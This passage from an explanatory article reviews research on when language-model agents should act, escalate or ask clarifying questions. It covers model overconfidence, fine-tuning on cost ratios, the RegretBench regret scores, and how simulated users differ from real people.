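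The models also misjudged their own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its accuracy from how often it escalated when it wasn't given the accuracy information, and found overconfidence in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and type of case. An overconfident model escalates too rarely even if its threshold is right. If it overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points and uses a threshold of 75 percent, it will act whenever its true accuracy is above 65 percent. At 65 percent, the expected cost of acting is 1.4 times the cost of escalating.

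Two models were then told that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalation. The table shows how often each model made the better choice between acting and escalating.

| | No costs stated | Costs stated | More reasoning | Costs and more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Telling Qwen3.5-9B the costs made little difference unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning had not helped Berant and colleagues' untrained Gemma 2 model respond to prices. Qwen's escalation task was easier in one respect, because the prompt gave the accuracy, while Gemma had to estimate how much a question would help.

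DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in almost every test, including those on film recommendations, which were not in its training data. The tests used the same six cost ratios as the training, so they provide less evidence about unfamiliar ratios than Berant and colleagues' experiment does.

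When the prompt didn't give the accuracy, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and calculated correctly from it. It still chose correctly about 84 percent of the time overall, because the exact accuracy hardly matters at extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of 4, where it does matter, the model was right only 48 to 68 percent of the time. It had learned to use a probability but not to estimate one, which is the harder part when an instruction leaves something out. An agent that doesn't notice the omission won't ask about it even when the cost of asking is low, and the same is true of a robot that treats its stated reward as final.

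### Scoring the whole conversation

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a single score to evaluate when a model asks, what it asks and when it stops. In the paper's benchmark, RegretBench, a model earns 1 for identifying what the user meant. It loses a small amount for each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) it produces and is penalised for unhelpful questions. Regret is the difference between the model's score and a reference planner's. Normalised regret is 0 for a model that matches the planner and 1 for one that does no better than answering at once.

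| Model | Correct meaning | Questions | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning almost equally often, but Llama 4 Scout asked nearly twice as many questions. By this measure, its questions were hardly worth asking. K2Think scored low mainly because it used about 11 times as many tokens per question as Llama 4 Scout. Token counts are a poor measure of human effort, because a short question may take a long time to answer.

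Even the best model had a normalised regret above one half, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Some of the models' regret may be unavoidable, though, because the planner works from the benchmark's list of possible meanings, while the models have to work out the possibilities themselves.

In a test based on product searches, Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest regret of three models, at 0.99. Its questions helped it find the right product, but their cost offset nearly all the benefit. Grok 4.1 Fast had a regret of 2.0 and would have done better by recommending a product immediately.

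### What simulated users leave out

Language models played the users in all these experiments except "Act or Escalate?", where escalating only added a cost to the calculation. Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations, but they are usually more dependable than people. The simulated user in HiL-Bench has every missing requirement and supplies it immediately. A real manager may not have decided how quick a "quick" pit stop is, or may give a figure and change it the next day.

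The simulator can also affect how often a model learns to ask. Li and colleagues repeated their training with two smaller models simulating the user. The trained model asked about 86 percent of ambiguous queries with a 7-billion-parameter simulator, almost the same as before, but asked about only 46 percent with a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller simulator's answer matched the user's intended meaning in only one of eight conversations checked. A model trained with unreliable users may learn that asking is useless, and may then ask too little when a user would have answered well.

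Ta and colleagues varied the user's behaviour. When users contradicted themselves, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 questions per conversation instead of 1.1, but found the right meaning in 67 percent of conversations instead of 71. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more questions, 2.5 instead of 1.6, and its success rate hardly changed. The researchers specified in advance how these users would be difficult, and they acknowledge that such personas cannot fully represent real people.

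The simulated users have no other tasks, don't lose their train of thought when a question interrupts them, and don't give up on an assistant that keeps asking. The penalties for asking in these experiments are therefore assumptions. Berant and colleagues' α of 20 means that one question is worth 20 points of accuracy, but nobody checked whether any user would agree.

Assuming a constant cost per question may also be wrong, because a person may find each question more annoying than the last. Suppose each of four answers is worth 2.5 points, and the questions cost 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in turn. The agent should stop after two questions, for a net gain of 2 points. An agent that assumed a constant cost of 2 points would ask all four, for a total cost of 10 points and no net gain. The costs would be higher still if several agents were interrupting the same person.

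To set a realistic penalty for asking questions, a developer would have to observe people at work. The developer could usefully measure how long people take to reply, how long they need to return to what they were doing, and how often they ignore a question or abandon the assistant. People may also behave differently once they know that an assistant asks many questions, for example by writing fuller instructions or by approving whatever it proposes. A simulator with a fixed prompt cannot reproduce these changes.
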